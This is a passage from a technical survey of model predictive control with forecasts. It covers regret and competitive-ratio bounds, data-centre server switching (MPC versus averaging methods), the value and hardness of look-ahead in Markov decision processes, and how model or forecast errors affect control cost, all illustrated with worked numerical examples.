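The condition requires far more look-ahead than the running example needs. A single forecast and no terminal cost are enough for stability there, because the controller applies −0.5(x + w), which halves every deviation. Working out the curvatures by hand gives λ = 0.451 and C = 13.3, and with these constants the condition requires k = 10. With the paper's general formulas for the constants, which must cover all systems with the same bounds, it requires a k of more than 1,900. The theorem explains why regret falls exponentially with look-ahead, but it is a poor guide to choosing k.

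### Why the ratio proof ends every plan at the origin

A competitive ratio is harder to prove, because the controller's excess cost must stay small relative to the optimal cost even when the optimal cost is small. Lin and colleagues obtain a ratio of 1 + O(λ^k), without assuming bounded disturbances, for a version of MPC in which every plan must end at the origin. Controllability ensures that such plans exist whenever k is at least d.

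Requiring each plan to end at zero links the controller's errors to the optimal cost. A plan goes wrong because it ends in a different place from the optimal path. When it ends at zero, the difference is the size of the optimal state at that time, and that state also adds to the full-information planner's cost. The plan's end can therefore be far from the optimal path only when the optimal cost is high. Without the requirement, a plan could end far from the optimal path at a moment when that path was at zero and incurred no cost.

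In the five-step example, suppose the best path from the current state passes through x* at the end of the window. If a plan ends at zero instead, its first action is off by x*/55. The resulting regret is 2.618 × (x*/55)², which is less than 0.1% of the best path's cost of x*² at the end of the window.

The full proof must also allow for the growing distance between the controller's path and the optimal one. It bounds the squared distance at each step by a weighted sum of the earlier squared distances plus a small multiple of the optimal cost. If k is large enough, the weights add up to less than 1 and the sum of all squared distances is at most of order λ^(2k) times the optimum. The condition is again k ≥ d, together with

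k ≥ ln[6C⁶ / ((1 − ε)λ²(1 − λ)²(1 − λ²)²)] / (4 ln(1/λ))

for some ε between 0 and 1. With the constants worked out by hand, this means k = 7 in the running example, but the guaranteed ratio does not fall below 1.1 until k = 36. MPC with the exact terminal cost achieves that with k = 2 and without ending its plans at the origin. The origin requirement is therefore a convenience of the proof, at least in this case, and Lin and colleagues suggest that future work may be able to relax it.

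### Nonlinear dynamics and limits

Neither guarantee covers limits on states or actions, or nonlinear dynamics. But the same regret argument can extend to a wider class of problems if someone can prove a suitable sensitivity bound for them.

Na and Anitescu (2019), in *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming*, study problems with nonlinear dynamics and costs and no limits on states or actions. They prove that a small change at step i affects the optimal state and action at step k by at most a constant times ρ^|k−i|, where ρ is below 1 and does not depend on the horizon. The bound requires the linear approximation to the system around the optimal plan to be uniformly controllable. It also requires any small departure from the plan that respects the dynamics to raise the cost by at least a fixed multiple of the square of its size, after allowing for the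 curvature of the dynamics.

The cost of an individual step may still curve downwards. In Na and Anitescu's example, with all reference values at zero, the next state equals the present action, x(t+1) = u(t), and each step costs μ₁u² − μ₂x², with μ₁ greater than μ₂. The negative term lowers the cost as the state moves away from zero. Moving that term one step earlier gives a cost of (μ₁ − μ₂)u², which is positive. The general proof shifts costs between steps in a similar way until every step has a positive cost, without changing the best plan.

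Na and Anitescu also solved this example numerically over 40 and 60 steps and found that the effect of a change declined steadily and exponentially on both sides of the changed step. This result only weakly supports the theorem, because the exact effect is zero beyond the neighbouring steps. Each action in the example affects only two terms of the cost, and no other action affects those terms. The gradual decline further away can only be numerical error in the solver.

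*Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Graph-Structured Nonlinear Programs* (Shin, Anitescu and Zavala, 2021) allows for limits on states and actions. It treats the steps of a plan as points on a line, each linked to its neighbours, and also covers other networks, such as supply chains. The effect of a change at one point on another fades with the number of links between them, provided that two conditions hold. The cost must curve upwards in every direction that the binding constraints leave open, and no binding constraint may be a combination of the others, even approximately. The binding constraints are the dynamics and those limits that the plan exactly reaches.

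The guaranteed decay can be very slow. For the matrix M above, the underlying estimate gives a factor of 0.96 per step instead of 0.382, partly because the estimate must also cover the matrices with negative eigenvalues that arise from constraints.

Both results are local, because Na and Anitescu bound a derivative and Shin and colleagues allow only data close to those of a known solution. A regret bound also requires the controller's actual path to stay in the region where the sensitivity bound holds. In 2022, Lin and others studied nonlinear dynamics and constraints, as well as forecast errors.

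### Nonlinear systems that become linear with extra coordinates

For some nonlinear systems a regret bound follows from linear theory, because adding coordinates makes their dynamics exactly linear. Such a set of coordinates is a Koopman linear embedding. Pai, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Tracking with Predictions for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding*, give this example:

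z₁(t+1) = 0.99 z₁(t), z₂(t+1) = z₂(t) + z₁(t)² + u(t).

The z₁² term makes the system nonlinear. But z₁² is multiplied by 0.99² = 0.9801 at every step, so adding it as a third coordinate makes all three equations linear.

Pai and colleagues study a controller that follows a moving target and knows the target's next W positions. Its plans must be combinations of stretches of recorded data, because it does not know the dynamics or the embedding. They show that if the embedding is exact and the data are rich enough, the controller chooses the same actions as MPC with the true nonlinear model. Its regret is O(W²λ^(2W)T) once W is long enough for stability, and it needs no terminal cost.

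Lin and colleagues' theorem would not apply here. The added coordinates have no cost of their own, and the system is not controllable because no action affects z₁. Pai and colleagues assume only the weaker conditions for the Riccati equation, which allow uncontrollable parts of the state if they decay on their own.

In a 200-step simulation of a similar system, regret fell exponentially as W grew. The bound does not explain such a fast decline. The slowest closed-loop factor is 0.99, for z₁, and the bound's λ is at least halfway between that factor and 1, so λ is at least 0.995. Increasing W by one therefore reduces λ^(2W) by at most 1%, and growth in the factor W² can outweigh that reduction until W is about 200, the length of the whole simulation.

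An exact embedding is a strong assumption, and the targets must also be known exactly within the window. Pai and colleagues leave disturbances, approximate embeddings and imperfect predictions to future work.

### When control is lost or a limit binds

Suppose the controller in the running example can act now but then has no control for ten steps, perhaps because of planned maintenance. The present action is the last chance to prepare for anything that happens during the outage. Minimising the total cost over u(0) gives a disturbance j steps ahead, for j from 1 to 10, the weight

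(10 − j + 1.618) / 12.618.

| Steps ahead | Weight with normal control | Weight before the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.524 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.128 |

The weights now decrease linearly. Leaving out a one-unit disturbance five steps ahead makes the present action wrong by 0.524, and this error adds 3.5 to the objective. With normal control, the error in the present action from the same omission adds only 0.00007. In an outage of m steps, a disturbance halfway through has a weight of about one half however large m is, so no fixed C and λ can cover outages of every length. Uniform controllability also fails, because when outages can be arbitrarily long, no fixed number of steps is enough to reach every state.

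Limits on the actions can have the same effect even when the equipment is working. Before a long cold spell, the best plan may set the next ten actions to full power while the present action is still below the limit. Small changes in the forecast don't alter those ten actions, so only the present one can respond before the limit stops binding, and the weights are the same as before the outage. Shin and colleagues' conditions hold for any fixed number of such steps. But as the number grows, the margin by which the binding constraints are independent shrinks towards zero, and the guaranteed decay factor approaches 1.

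A binding limit on the state can instead keep later disturbances from affecting the present action. If x(3) stays at its limit despite small changes in w(3) and all later disturbances, the steps before and after it become separate problems, and those changes have no effect on the present action.

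## Problems in which a longer look-ahead helps slowly or not at all

In linear-quadratic problems, each further step of exact forecast removes a fixed share of the remaining regret. Progress is much slower for a data centre that saves electricity by switching off idle servers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Online algorithms for geographical load balancing*, show that with identical servers and a look-ahead of k steps, MPC's guaranteed loss shrinks like 1/k, so halving it takes twice the look-ahead. With different kinds of server, MPC can do badly, and a longer look-ahead may not reduce the guaranteed loss at all.

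### One kind of server

At each step an operator chooses the number of running servers x(t), knowing demand and prices for k steps, counting the current one. The total cost is the sum over all steps of

h_t(x(t)) + β max(0, x(t) − x(t−1)).

The operating cost h_t covers electricity and the revenue lost through slow service. It is convex, meaning its slope never falls as x grows, but it may be a straight line. Starting a server costs β and stopping one is free. This type of problem is called online convex optimisation with switching costs. Other examples are running power stations that are expensive to ramp up and streaming video whose quality should not change abruptly.

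Lin (2013), in *Algorithmic Challenges in Green Data Centers*, proves that with identical servers MPC has a competitive ratio of at most

1 + β/(ke),

where e is the least that a running server can cost per step. The MPC here has no terminal cost. Lin's simulations use ten-minute steps and a β worth between half an hour and an hour of running. Taking e = 1 and β = 6, the bound is 7 for k = 1, 3 for k = 3 and 1.5 for k = 12.

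A small example shows that the bound is tight. Suppose there is always one server's worth of work, which costs 1 per step on the operator's own server and 1.4 on a rented one. Starting the operator's server costs 6. With k = 12, switching to it would save only 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 within the window, so MPC keeps renting. Every later window is the same, so MPC never switches, and its cost is 40% above the optimum. With k = 16, the saving is 6.4 and MPC starts the server at once. But for every k there is a rental price just below 1 + 6/k at which MPC never switches. A terminal credit for a server that is still running would fix this case, though the right credit depends on demand and prices beyond the forecast.

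### Several kinds of server

Lin constructs a case with several kinds of server in which MPC's ratio approaches 1 + β/e, its bound for k = 1, however long the window is. There are many data centres and as many types of job. Centre 1 stores only the data for type 1 jobs, centre 2 stores the data for types 1 and 2, and so on. A centre is extremely inefficient at jobs whose data it lacks. Servers in higher-numbered centres cost a tiny amount more to start and a tiny amount less to run. Ignoring these differences, suppose every server costs 6 to start and 1 per step to run, and there is one server's worth of work at a time. With k = 3, MPC behaves as follows.

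| Step | Job types in the window | MPC starts a server in | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | centre 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | centre 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | centre 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | centre 4 | 7 |

At step 2, a job of type 2 appears at the end of the window. MPC will need centre 2 by step 4, and because that centre is slightly cheaper to run, the best plan is to move there immediately. Under this plan, the new server would be used for the whole window. But one step later a job of type 3 appears, and MPC stops using the server it has just paid for.

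A planner with full information starts a server in the last centre and leaves it on. With 100 centres, MPC's total cost is 702 against an optimum of 108, a ratio of 6.5. With 1,000 centres, the ratio is 6.9 whether the window is 3 steps or 12. The construction needs far more centres than steps in the window, so it doesn't show what happens with two or three kinds of server and a very long window.

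### Averaging staggered plans

Each of those plans would have been reasonable if MPC had carried it out. Lin and colleagues therefore propose Averaging Fixed Horizon Control (AFHC), which uses k planners. Each planner makes a plan for k steps and follows it to the end before making another. Their starting times are staggered so that exactly one replans at each step. AFHC sets the number of servers to the average of the k planned numbers.

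The proof that this works is short.

1. When a planner replans, it could start whatever servers the full-information optimum has running at that moment and then copy the optimum until the end of its window. Starting them costs at most β for each server.
2. The planner's own plan is the cheapest for its window, so it costs no more than that.
3. Add this up over all windows of all k planners. Every step is the start of a window for exactly one planner, so the k planners together pay at most k times the optimum, plus β for each server that the optimum has running, counted at every step.
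4. Divide by k. Because the costs are convex, the average of the plans costs no more than the plans do on average.
5. The optimum itself pays at least e for every running server at every step. The excess is therefore at most β/(ke) times the optimum.

With several kinds of server, the largest β/e among them replaces β/e. In the bad case above with k = 3, each planner changes centre every third step, and AFHC's cost settles at 1 + 6/3 = 3 per step instead of 7. Averaging assumes that planned numbers of servers can be fractional, which is a reasonable approximation for thousands of servers but not for one.

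AFHC can also be far from optimal. Lin gives a second example with two kinds of server. Suppose the first kind costs 2.5 to start and 2 per step to run, and the second costs 6 to start and 1 per step to run. With k = 4 and one idle step at the end of the first window, MPC picks the first kind because it costs 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 over that window, against 9 for the second. Switching later would cost 6 and save only 4 per window, so MPC never switches and its running cost stays at 2 per step. One of AFHC's four planners starts a fully loaded window with its servers off and therefore picks the second kind. AFHC then costs 1.75 per step, against an optimum of 1.

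With identical servers, MPC never costs more than AFHC, and under realistic loads the two cost nearly the same. Lin simulated two days of operation at ten data centres across the United States, using recorded demand, wind and sunshine, and found both methods nearly optimal.

Chen (2018), in *Online Algorithms*, places the two methods at the ends of one family, Committed Horizon Control. Its planners look k steps ahead but carry out only the first v steps of each plan, and the controller averages v staggered planners. Setting v = 1 gives MPC and v = k gives AFHC. In the case with many centres, each planner changes centre every v steps, so the cost per step is 1 + 6/v. With k = 12 this gives:

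| Steps carried out, v | 1 (MPC) | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 (AFHC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run cost per step | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Forecast errors are a reason to make the commitment shorter, because a long commitment delays the response to them. Chen aims to choose v according to how the errors behave.

### What curvature changes

The slow rate is not peculiar to these methods. Return to the operator who can either run a server or rent one, and let both cost 1 in ordinary steps. In every k-th step, a coin toss makes one of them 3 dearer, the rented server on heads and the operator's own on tails. A window of k steps always contains exactly one toss. Staying with either option costs an extra 1.5 per toss on average. Following the coin means paying 6 whenever heads comes after tails, one time in four, which is again 1.5. Dynamic programming confirms that no policy based on one toss at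 a time does better. With full information the extra cost is 1.0 per toss, so every controller has a competitive ratio of at least

(k + 1.5)/(k + 1) = 1 + 0.5/(k + 1).

No algorithm can therefore improve faster than 1/k in this problem.

If only the surcharges and starts have a cost, the ratio is at least 1.5/1.0 = 1.5 for every k. The guarantees for AFHC and MPC both depend on e being positive, because the optimum then incurs a cost while the controller waits for information.

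In *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions*, Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) prove a related limit without assuming a positive e. Even with exact forecasts over a fixed look-ahead of any length, no algorithm can both keep its competitive ratio bounded and make its static regret grow more slowly than T. This holds even for a single number x and straight-line costs, whereas in linear control one algorithm can achieve both goals without any forecast. They consider it too optimistic to assume perfect forecasts inside the window and too pessimistic to assume an adversary beyond it. They show that when forecasts instead have random errors that grow with distance, AFHC with a fixed window length usually achieves both goals on average.

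Whether a longer look-ahead brings exponential improvement depends mainly on the curvature of the costs. With linear costs, the best plan goes to one extreme or the other. In the rental example with k = 12, raising the price from 1.49 to 1.51 changes the plan from no server to one, so a little missing information about the future can reverse the present decision. If the operating cost curves upwards everywhere, the same missing information changes the best decision only slightly, and the loss is proportional to the square of that change.

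Li, Qu and Li (2018), in *Online Optimization with Predictions and Switching Costs*, work out the curved case. The curvature of each operating cost lies between α and l, both positive, and a change in x costs (β/2) times its square. As in the tracking problem with changing costs, the rate of improvement depends on the condition number, which here is

Q = (l + 4β)/α.

With a similar gradient method, each extra step of look-ahead multiplies the regret bound by 1 − 1/√Q, where Q is the condition number. The lower limit on this factor for any algorithm is the same function of Q as before. In the running example with a moving target, reducing the operating cost's curvature α to a hundredth raises Q from 5 to 401. This raises the method's factor from 0.553 to 0.950 and the limit from 0.146 to 0.819. As α approaches zero, both approach 1, and the guarantee of exponential improvement disappears.

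The shape of the switching cost also affects how much a longer look-ahead helps. A cost proportional to the change, as for servers, has a kink at zero, so the best plan can stay at one constant level for a long stretch. That level depends equally on every step of the stretch, so the influence of later steps does not fade. The competitive ratio of 1 + O(λ^k) for time-varying linear systems also relies on costs that are smooth and curved.

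Li and colleagues compared their gradient method with MPC on three power stations that had to balance recorded demand and wind power over five days, in five-minute steps. Regret fell exponentially with look-ahead for both methods. The gradient method needed almost twice the look-ahead to reach the same regret, but computed each decision 40 to 75 times faster.

### The value of look-ahead in Markov decision processes

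In a Markov decision process, look-ahead can be worth far more than in either kind of problem above. The agent, as this literature calls the controller, collects rewards instead of paying costs. It knows all the probabilities, and a look-ahead of k also reveals the actual outcomes of the next k steps before it acts. Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best agent without look-ahead to the best agent that can see the next k rewards. With A actions and H steps in total, the first always earns at least

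1 / ((H − k + 1) A^k)

of what the second earns, and for longer look-aheads some environments come close to this. With two actions and ten steps, a look-ahead of four can multiply the reward by more than 100, but never by more than 112.

The extreme environments are trees with very large, very rare rewards at the ends of their branches. An agent with look-ahead waits at the root until a reward appears and then walks to it, while an agent without look-ahead has to pick a branch without knowing where a reward will appear. The number of branches within reach multiplies by A with each step, and the value of look-ahead can grow by the same factor.

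A longer look-ahead adds nothing when actions have no influence on the next state, because seeing the immediate rewards is enough. In a stopping problem, where an agent sees one offer at a time and may accept only one, seeing every offer in advance at most doubles the expected reward. Suppose the first offer is worth 1, and the second is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. An agent that sees only the current offer earns 1 on average, whether it takes the first offer or waits for the second. An agent that sees both in advance earns 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 on average.

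Seeing the next state can help even more than seeing the next reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (2024) describes an environment in which one step of state look-ahead raises the achievable reward from order H·A^(−H/2) to order H.

### When planning with look-ahead is hard

Using look-ahead information well can require an impractical amount of computation. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* that an agent that sees one step ahead, to the state each action would lead to, can compute its best policy in polynomial time (the work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size). With a look-ahead of two or more steps, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

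The proof uses an agent that stands outside a room and may enter or wait. From outside, the look-ahead shows which few of many possible prizes are in the room, but not their values. Once inside, the agent sees the values and takes the largest prize. Entering is therefore worth the expected maximum of the prizes on offer, while waiting brings a new random selection. To decide whether to wait, the agent must know whether a much better selection exists, and finding the selection with the highest expected maximum is NP-hard. Pla and colleagues conclude that any MPC controller that runs in polynomial time must be suboptimal in some such problems.

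MPC can also fail by a wide margin. Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, considers an agent that must choose between a corridor and a tree, both as long as its look-ahead. The agent sees the rewards at the far end only after choosing, so MPC must rely on values it assigned to the final states in advance. The usual method computes these values by working backwards, so they depend on the rewards at each state but not on how the agent gets there.

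In an example with two actions and a look-ahead of ten, one kind of final state always gives a reward of 1/32. In the other kind, each of the two actions has a 1/1,024 chance of giving a reward of 1, so the state yields about 0.002 on average.

- If MPC values the certain payment more, put it at the end of the corridor and the rare rewards throughout the tree. MPC takes the corridor and earns 0.031. From the root of the tree, the agent would have seen all 1,024 possible rewards and had a 63% chance of finding one to walk to.
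- If MPC values the rare reward more, swap the two. MPC again takes the corridor and earns 0.002 instead of 0.031.

However MPC ranks the two states, its reward is at most a sixteenth of the optimum, and the gap widens exponentially with the look-ahead. This difficulty does not arise in the linear-quadratic problem, because known disturbances only add a linear term and a constant to the future cost.

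Carrying out whole plans, which helped with the servers, does not solve this problem. Merlis proves that using look-ahead in batches of any fixed length can also be exponentially worse than optimal, because a batch may end when the agent is already deep inside a tree. Merlis proposes choosing the length of each batch based on the current state, so that the agent can take one step to the root of a tree and use its full look-ahead from there. Dynamic programming efficiently finds the best policy of this kind, though that policy may still be worse than the true optimum.

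Pla and colleagues had suggested that the problem might become easier if later rewards counted for much less. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) show that exact planning is NP-hard for every fixed discount factor. Their proof rewards the agent for waiting by just enough to offset the loss from delay. They also show that a policy arbitrarily close to the optimum can be found in polynomial time for any fixed look-ahead. Their algorithm draws N random samples of what the look-ahead might reveal and solves a smaller problem built from them. It then plans through the outcomes it actually sees, using the solution to the smaller problem for the terminal values. The work per iteration grows like N^(k+1), so only short look-aheads are practical.

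In a test on a wind farm with a battery, using noisy forecasts up to three steps ahead, the proposed method reportedly achieved substantially larger savings than existing methods. The MPC controller in that test gave no value to energy left in the battery at the end of its window, so the test does not show how much of the improvement over MPC came from better use of the forecasts and how much came from having a terminal value.

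## How forecasts go wrong, and why accuracy does not measure their value

The results on look-ahead mostly assume that the controller knows everything inside its window exactly. In practice, a plan depends on a disturbance forecast, a cost function and a model of the dynamics, and any of them can be wrong. A more accurate forecast can be less useful than a cruder one, and a controller can act optimally even when its model is badly wrong.

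### Sources of misspecification

Four of the examples below use the running system, starting from x = 10, and apply the infinite-horizon feedback that would be optimal if the planner's assumptions were true.

| What is wrong | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance forecast | The planner expects 0 and a disturbance of +5 arrives | The cost is 25 above the full-information optimum |
| Cost function | The planner assumes that acting costs twice its true price | The first action is −5 instead of −6.18, and the total cost is 166.7 instead of 161.8 |
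| Model parameter | The planner assumes that each action has twice its true effect | The first action is −4.14, and the total cost is 178.4 |
| Class of models | A house model contains only the air temperature, but the walls also store heat | Some error remains however much data the model is fitted to |
| Point forecast in place of a distribution | Demand is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the planner prepares for 5 | The average cost is 25 instead of 5 |
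| A system that changes | A rises from 1 to 1.618 after engineers have fitted the model | The old feedback no longer shrinks deviations, and the cost grows without limit |

The wrong price and the earlier two-step window both lead to the feedback u = −0.5x, so they raise the total cost by the same amount. The total cost alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether a controller's horizon is too short or its objective is wrong.

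In the house, the same air temperature can lead to different temperatures an hour later, depending on how warm the walls are. No model that uses only the present air temperature can predict both outcomes.

The demand example uses Polatov and Sabag's costs of 1 for an unsold item and 9 for a lost sale, and leaves out the purchase price. Stocking 5 items leaves 5 unsold half the time and loses 5 sales half the time, for an average cost of (5 + 45)/2 = 25. Stocking 10 leaves 10 unsold half the time, for an average cost of 5. Linear-quadratic control needs only the mean of the distribution, but the mean is not enough here because running short costs much more than overstocking.

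Measurements can also be wrong. *On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (2025) analyses a controller that plans with forecasts of uncertain parameters and starts each plan from a state measured with some error.

Errors in a disturbance forecast can cancel out. Let e(t) be the forecast disturbance minus the actual one. In the running example, these errors change the present action by

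−0.618 [e(t) + 0.382 e(t+1) + 0.146 e(t+2) + …].

An error of +1 in the current disturbance and one of −2.618 in the next therefore leave the present action exactly right, although mean squared error would count both. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) uses a different measure of forecast error. Looking further ahead may also help little when forecasts are noisy. In simulations in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021), forecast error soon became the main part of the regret, and a longer window could not remove it.

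### How a one-step error compounds

Suppose a system without actions follows x(t+1) = a x(t), but the model uses a slightly different factor, â. To predict several steps ahead, the model applies â repeatedly to its own predictions. If x(i) is the true state after i steps, the prediction error follows

e(i+1) = â e(i) + (â − a) x(i), starting from e(0) = 0.

Each step carries the old error forward and adds a new one. The next table shows the error starting from x = 10 when â is 0.05 too high.

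| True factor a | After 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 16.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 31.2 | 484 |

All three models are equally accurate one step ahead. Over more steps, the error in the stable system grows at first and then shrinks as the state does, while in the unstable system it soon makes the forecast useless. MPC discards these predictions when it measures the next state, so compounding error affects control only by changing the first action of each plan.

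### Single-step and multi-step models

One way to avoid compounding is to fit a separate predictor for each future step. The predictor for ten steps ahead then goes directly from the present measurement and the planned actions to the tenth state. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, compare three methods on stable linear systems with unknown dynamics:

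- a single-step model, fitted to one-step errors and applied repeatedly;
- a multi-step model, with a separate predictor for each of H future steps;
- an intermediate model, which also applies one step repeatedly but is fitted to the errors over all H steps.

When the measurements reveal the whole state and there is enough data, the errors of all three models shrink toward zero in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of measurements. The single-step model's error is never larger than the intermediate model's, which is never larger than the multi-step model's.

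One reason is that, for a system with one state and one action, a 24-step multi-step model has 600 coefficients, whereas a single-step model has two. The single-step model also uses the fact that the same dynamics apply at every step.

For example, in a system with one state, no actions and unit-variance noise, one can predict two steps ahead by squaring the fitted one-step factor or by fitting a two-step factor directly. Estimation error then adds about 4a²/N to the mean squared error with squaring and (1 + 3a²)/N with direct fitting, where a is the true one-step factor. These are 1/N and 1.75/N when a = 0.5, and 3.24/N and 3.43/N when a = 0.9. The advantage of squaring disappears as a approaches 1, though in larger systems some of it can remain as long as part of the state fades quickly.

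Multi-step models become more accurate than single-step models when the measurements hide part of the state or contain noise and the model treats them as complete. Suppose the true state shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the sensor adds noise with the same variance as the state. Half the variance of a reading is then noise, so the best factor for predicting the next reading is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. To predict five steps ahead, a single-step model applies this factor five times, which gives 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.018. A multi-step model uses the best five-step factor, which is 0.9⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 0.295 because the noise needs discounting only once. More data does not help the single-step model, since 0.45 is already the best one-step factor.

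The error can also be in the opposite direction. In an example from Somalwar and colleagues, the system has two states that are both multiplied by 0.9 at each step, but a noisy sensor measures only one of them. The fitted one-step factor approaches 0.99, so the repeated predictions fade much too slowly.

The multi-step model always has the smallest remaining error in such cases, because it is fitted separately for each step to give the best linear prediction. But the comparison limits every model to the latest measurement. A single-step model that also used earlier measurements could recover some of the hidden state and might not need separate predictors.

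Somalwar and colleagues then used the models in MPC with a 20-step horizon. In a fully measured two-state system, the single-step model's control cost approached the optimum fastest. The intermediate model predicted better than the multi-step model but controlled worse. With partial, noisy measurements of a similar system, only the multi-step model produced a stable controller. They suggest that fitting over many steps gives more weight to the slowly fading parts of the state, which matter most for stability, but they have not yet characterised when this happens. In a nonlinear system, prediction errors followed the same order as in the linear theory, with both full and partial measurements.

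### Prediction power

If accuracy does not determine control cost, one can measure the saving directly. Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control*, define the prediction power of a forecast as

(lowest expected cost without the forecast) − (lowest expected cost with it).

Both terms assume the best possible policy for the information available. A policy can always ignore the forecast, so prediction power is never negative. The definition extends the work of Yu and colleagues from exact forecasts to any signal that is statistically related to the disturbances.

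In a linear-quadratic problem with one state and one action, the best policy is

u(t) = −Kx(t) + ū(t), with ū(t) = −G[ŵ(t) + F ŵ(t+1) + F² ŵ(t+2) + …].

Here ŵ(t+j) is the expected disturbance given everything the controller has observed, including the forecasts. This is the full-information formula with expected values in place of actual ones, and MPC follows it if it plans with those expected values. When the disturbances are independent with zero mean, the saving per step is

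(R + B²P) × the variance of ū(t).

With several states and actions, the saving is the trace of the product of (R + B'PB) and the covariance matrix of ū(t). If past disturbances help predict later ones, only the variation in ū(t) that they leave unexplained counts. If the dynamics and costs change over time, the total saving is the sum of the savings at each step.

A forecast with no effect on ū(t) saves nothing, however accurate it is. In the running example, the saving is simply the variance of

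ŵ(t) + 0.382 ŵ(t+1) + 0.146 ŵ(t+2) + …,

so the controller needs a good estimate of this one weighted sum and not of each disturbance separately.

Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the same system. Each disturbance is the sum of three independent parts, each with variance 1. One forecaster reveals one part of the current disturbance and a different part of the next one. A second forecaster reveals only the weighted sum of all the parts the first has revealed so far that still matter. The first forecaster predicts the individual disturbances more accurately, but both forecasts save 2.146 per step because they lead to the same actions.

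### A more accurate forecast that is worth less

With two states, greater accuracy can go together with a smaller saving. Lin and colleagues use a cart whose position changes by 0.1 times its velocity at each step, and whose velocity changes by 0.1 times the action. Q is the identity matrix and R = 1. Independent disturbances with variance 1 act on both position and velocity. The best response to the current disturbances depends on

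(position disturbance) + 1.73 × (velocity disturbance),

and the saving is the variance of the controller's estimate of this sum.

Compare two forecasts of the current disturbances.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, position | Mean squared error, velocity | Saving per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals for position and velocity | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| Mainly a signal about their sum | 0.64 | 0.64 | 2.68 |

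The separate signals are more accurate for both disturbances but save 27% less than the forecast about the sum. Their estimates vary independently, so they often partly cancel when added. The other forecast's estimates nearly always move together, so their sum has a larger variance. If both forecasts had an error of 0.51, the one about the sum would save 3.65 per step, 86% more than the separate signals. All these savings are modest, since the cart's cost without any forecast is about 37 per step.

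Mean squared error misses the difference because it does not depend on A, B, Q or R. Lin and colleagues propose estimating prediction power from past data instead:

1. For each recorded disturbance sequence, calculate the part of the full-information action that depends on the disturbances.
2. Train one regression to predict this quantity without the forecasts and another to predict it with them.
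3. On data kept aside for testing, subtract the second regression's squared error from the first's. Weight the difference by R + B²P and add it up over all steps.

Prediction power is an upper limit on what a real controller saves. Suppose a forecast in the running example equals the current disturbance plus independent noise with the same variance. The best estimate of the disturbance is then half the forecast. A controller that uses this estimate saves 0.5 per step, while one that treats the forecast as exact saves nothing.

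Lin and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns how strongly to react to the latest forecast. Over 80,000 steps, its average saving approached the prediction power when the forecast concerned the current disturbance. When the same forecast arrived one step earlier, the saving stayed well below the prediction power. In that case, the best policy also uses the previous forecast, which the algorithm's rule left out.

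For problems that are not linear-quadratic, Lin and colleagues have no exact formula for prediction power, but they prove a lower bound on it under suitable conditions. Even forecasts that are only weakly related to the disturbances can then bring a definite improvement in performance. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* develops a similar analysis for Markov decision processes, where forecasts may contain errors or cover only some of the available actions.

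### When a wrong model gives the optimal action

A model can also make large errors that have no effect on the best action. Suppose the controller in the running example has no disturbance forecasts and plans with

x(t+1) = −x(t) − u(t),

so that both A and B have the wrong sign. From x = 10 it applies −6.18 and predicts a next state of −3.82, when the state will in fact be 3.82. Because positive and negative deviations cost the same, the plan has the right cost and the action is optimal. The same happens from every starting state and with every horizon. The model would fail if the controller had a forecast of a later disturbance, since it would then matter on which side of the target the state was.

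Anand, Kordabad and colleagues (2024), in *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control*, give general conditions of this kind. They consider a system with random transitions and discounted costs. V*(s) is the lowest expected future cost from state s under the true dynamics. A model leads to an optimal policy if

E[V*(true next state)] − E[V*(predicted next state)] = Δ

for every state and action, where Δ is a constant. The model may misjudge future costs, provided it does so by the same amount everywhere. The mirror-image model meets this condition with Δ equal to P times the variance of the disturbance.

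The condition is sufficient but not necessary. To obtain one that is both, Anand and colleagues look at the extra cost of an action, which is how much more it costs than the best action if all later decisions are optimal. There must be two strictly increasing functions α and β, both zero at zero, such that for every state and action

α(true extra cost) ≤ extra cost under the model ≤ β(true extra cost).

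The model's extra cost may include a correction that depends only on the state, since this does not affect the choice of action. The inequalities ensure that the model and the true system have the same best actions. For deterministic MPC, the result also assumes that the terminal cost is V*. All the conditions require the predicted paths to stay where costs are finite.

In the inventory example, a less accurate forecast can satisfy the condition. Suppose the planner assumes demand will be 10, when it is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Each item stocked below 10 then adds 9 to the planner's estimated cost, but only 4 to the true expected cost. Each item above 10 adds 1 to both. The estimated extra cost is therefore always between 1 and 2.25 times the true one, and the planner correctly stocks 10. A forecast of 5 has half the mean squared error (25 instead of 50), but it leads the planner to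 stock 5 items, which raises the true expected cost by 20.

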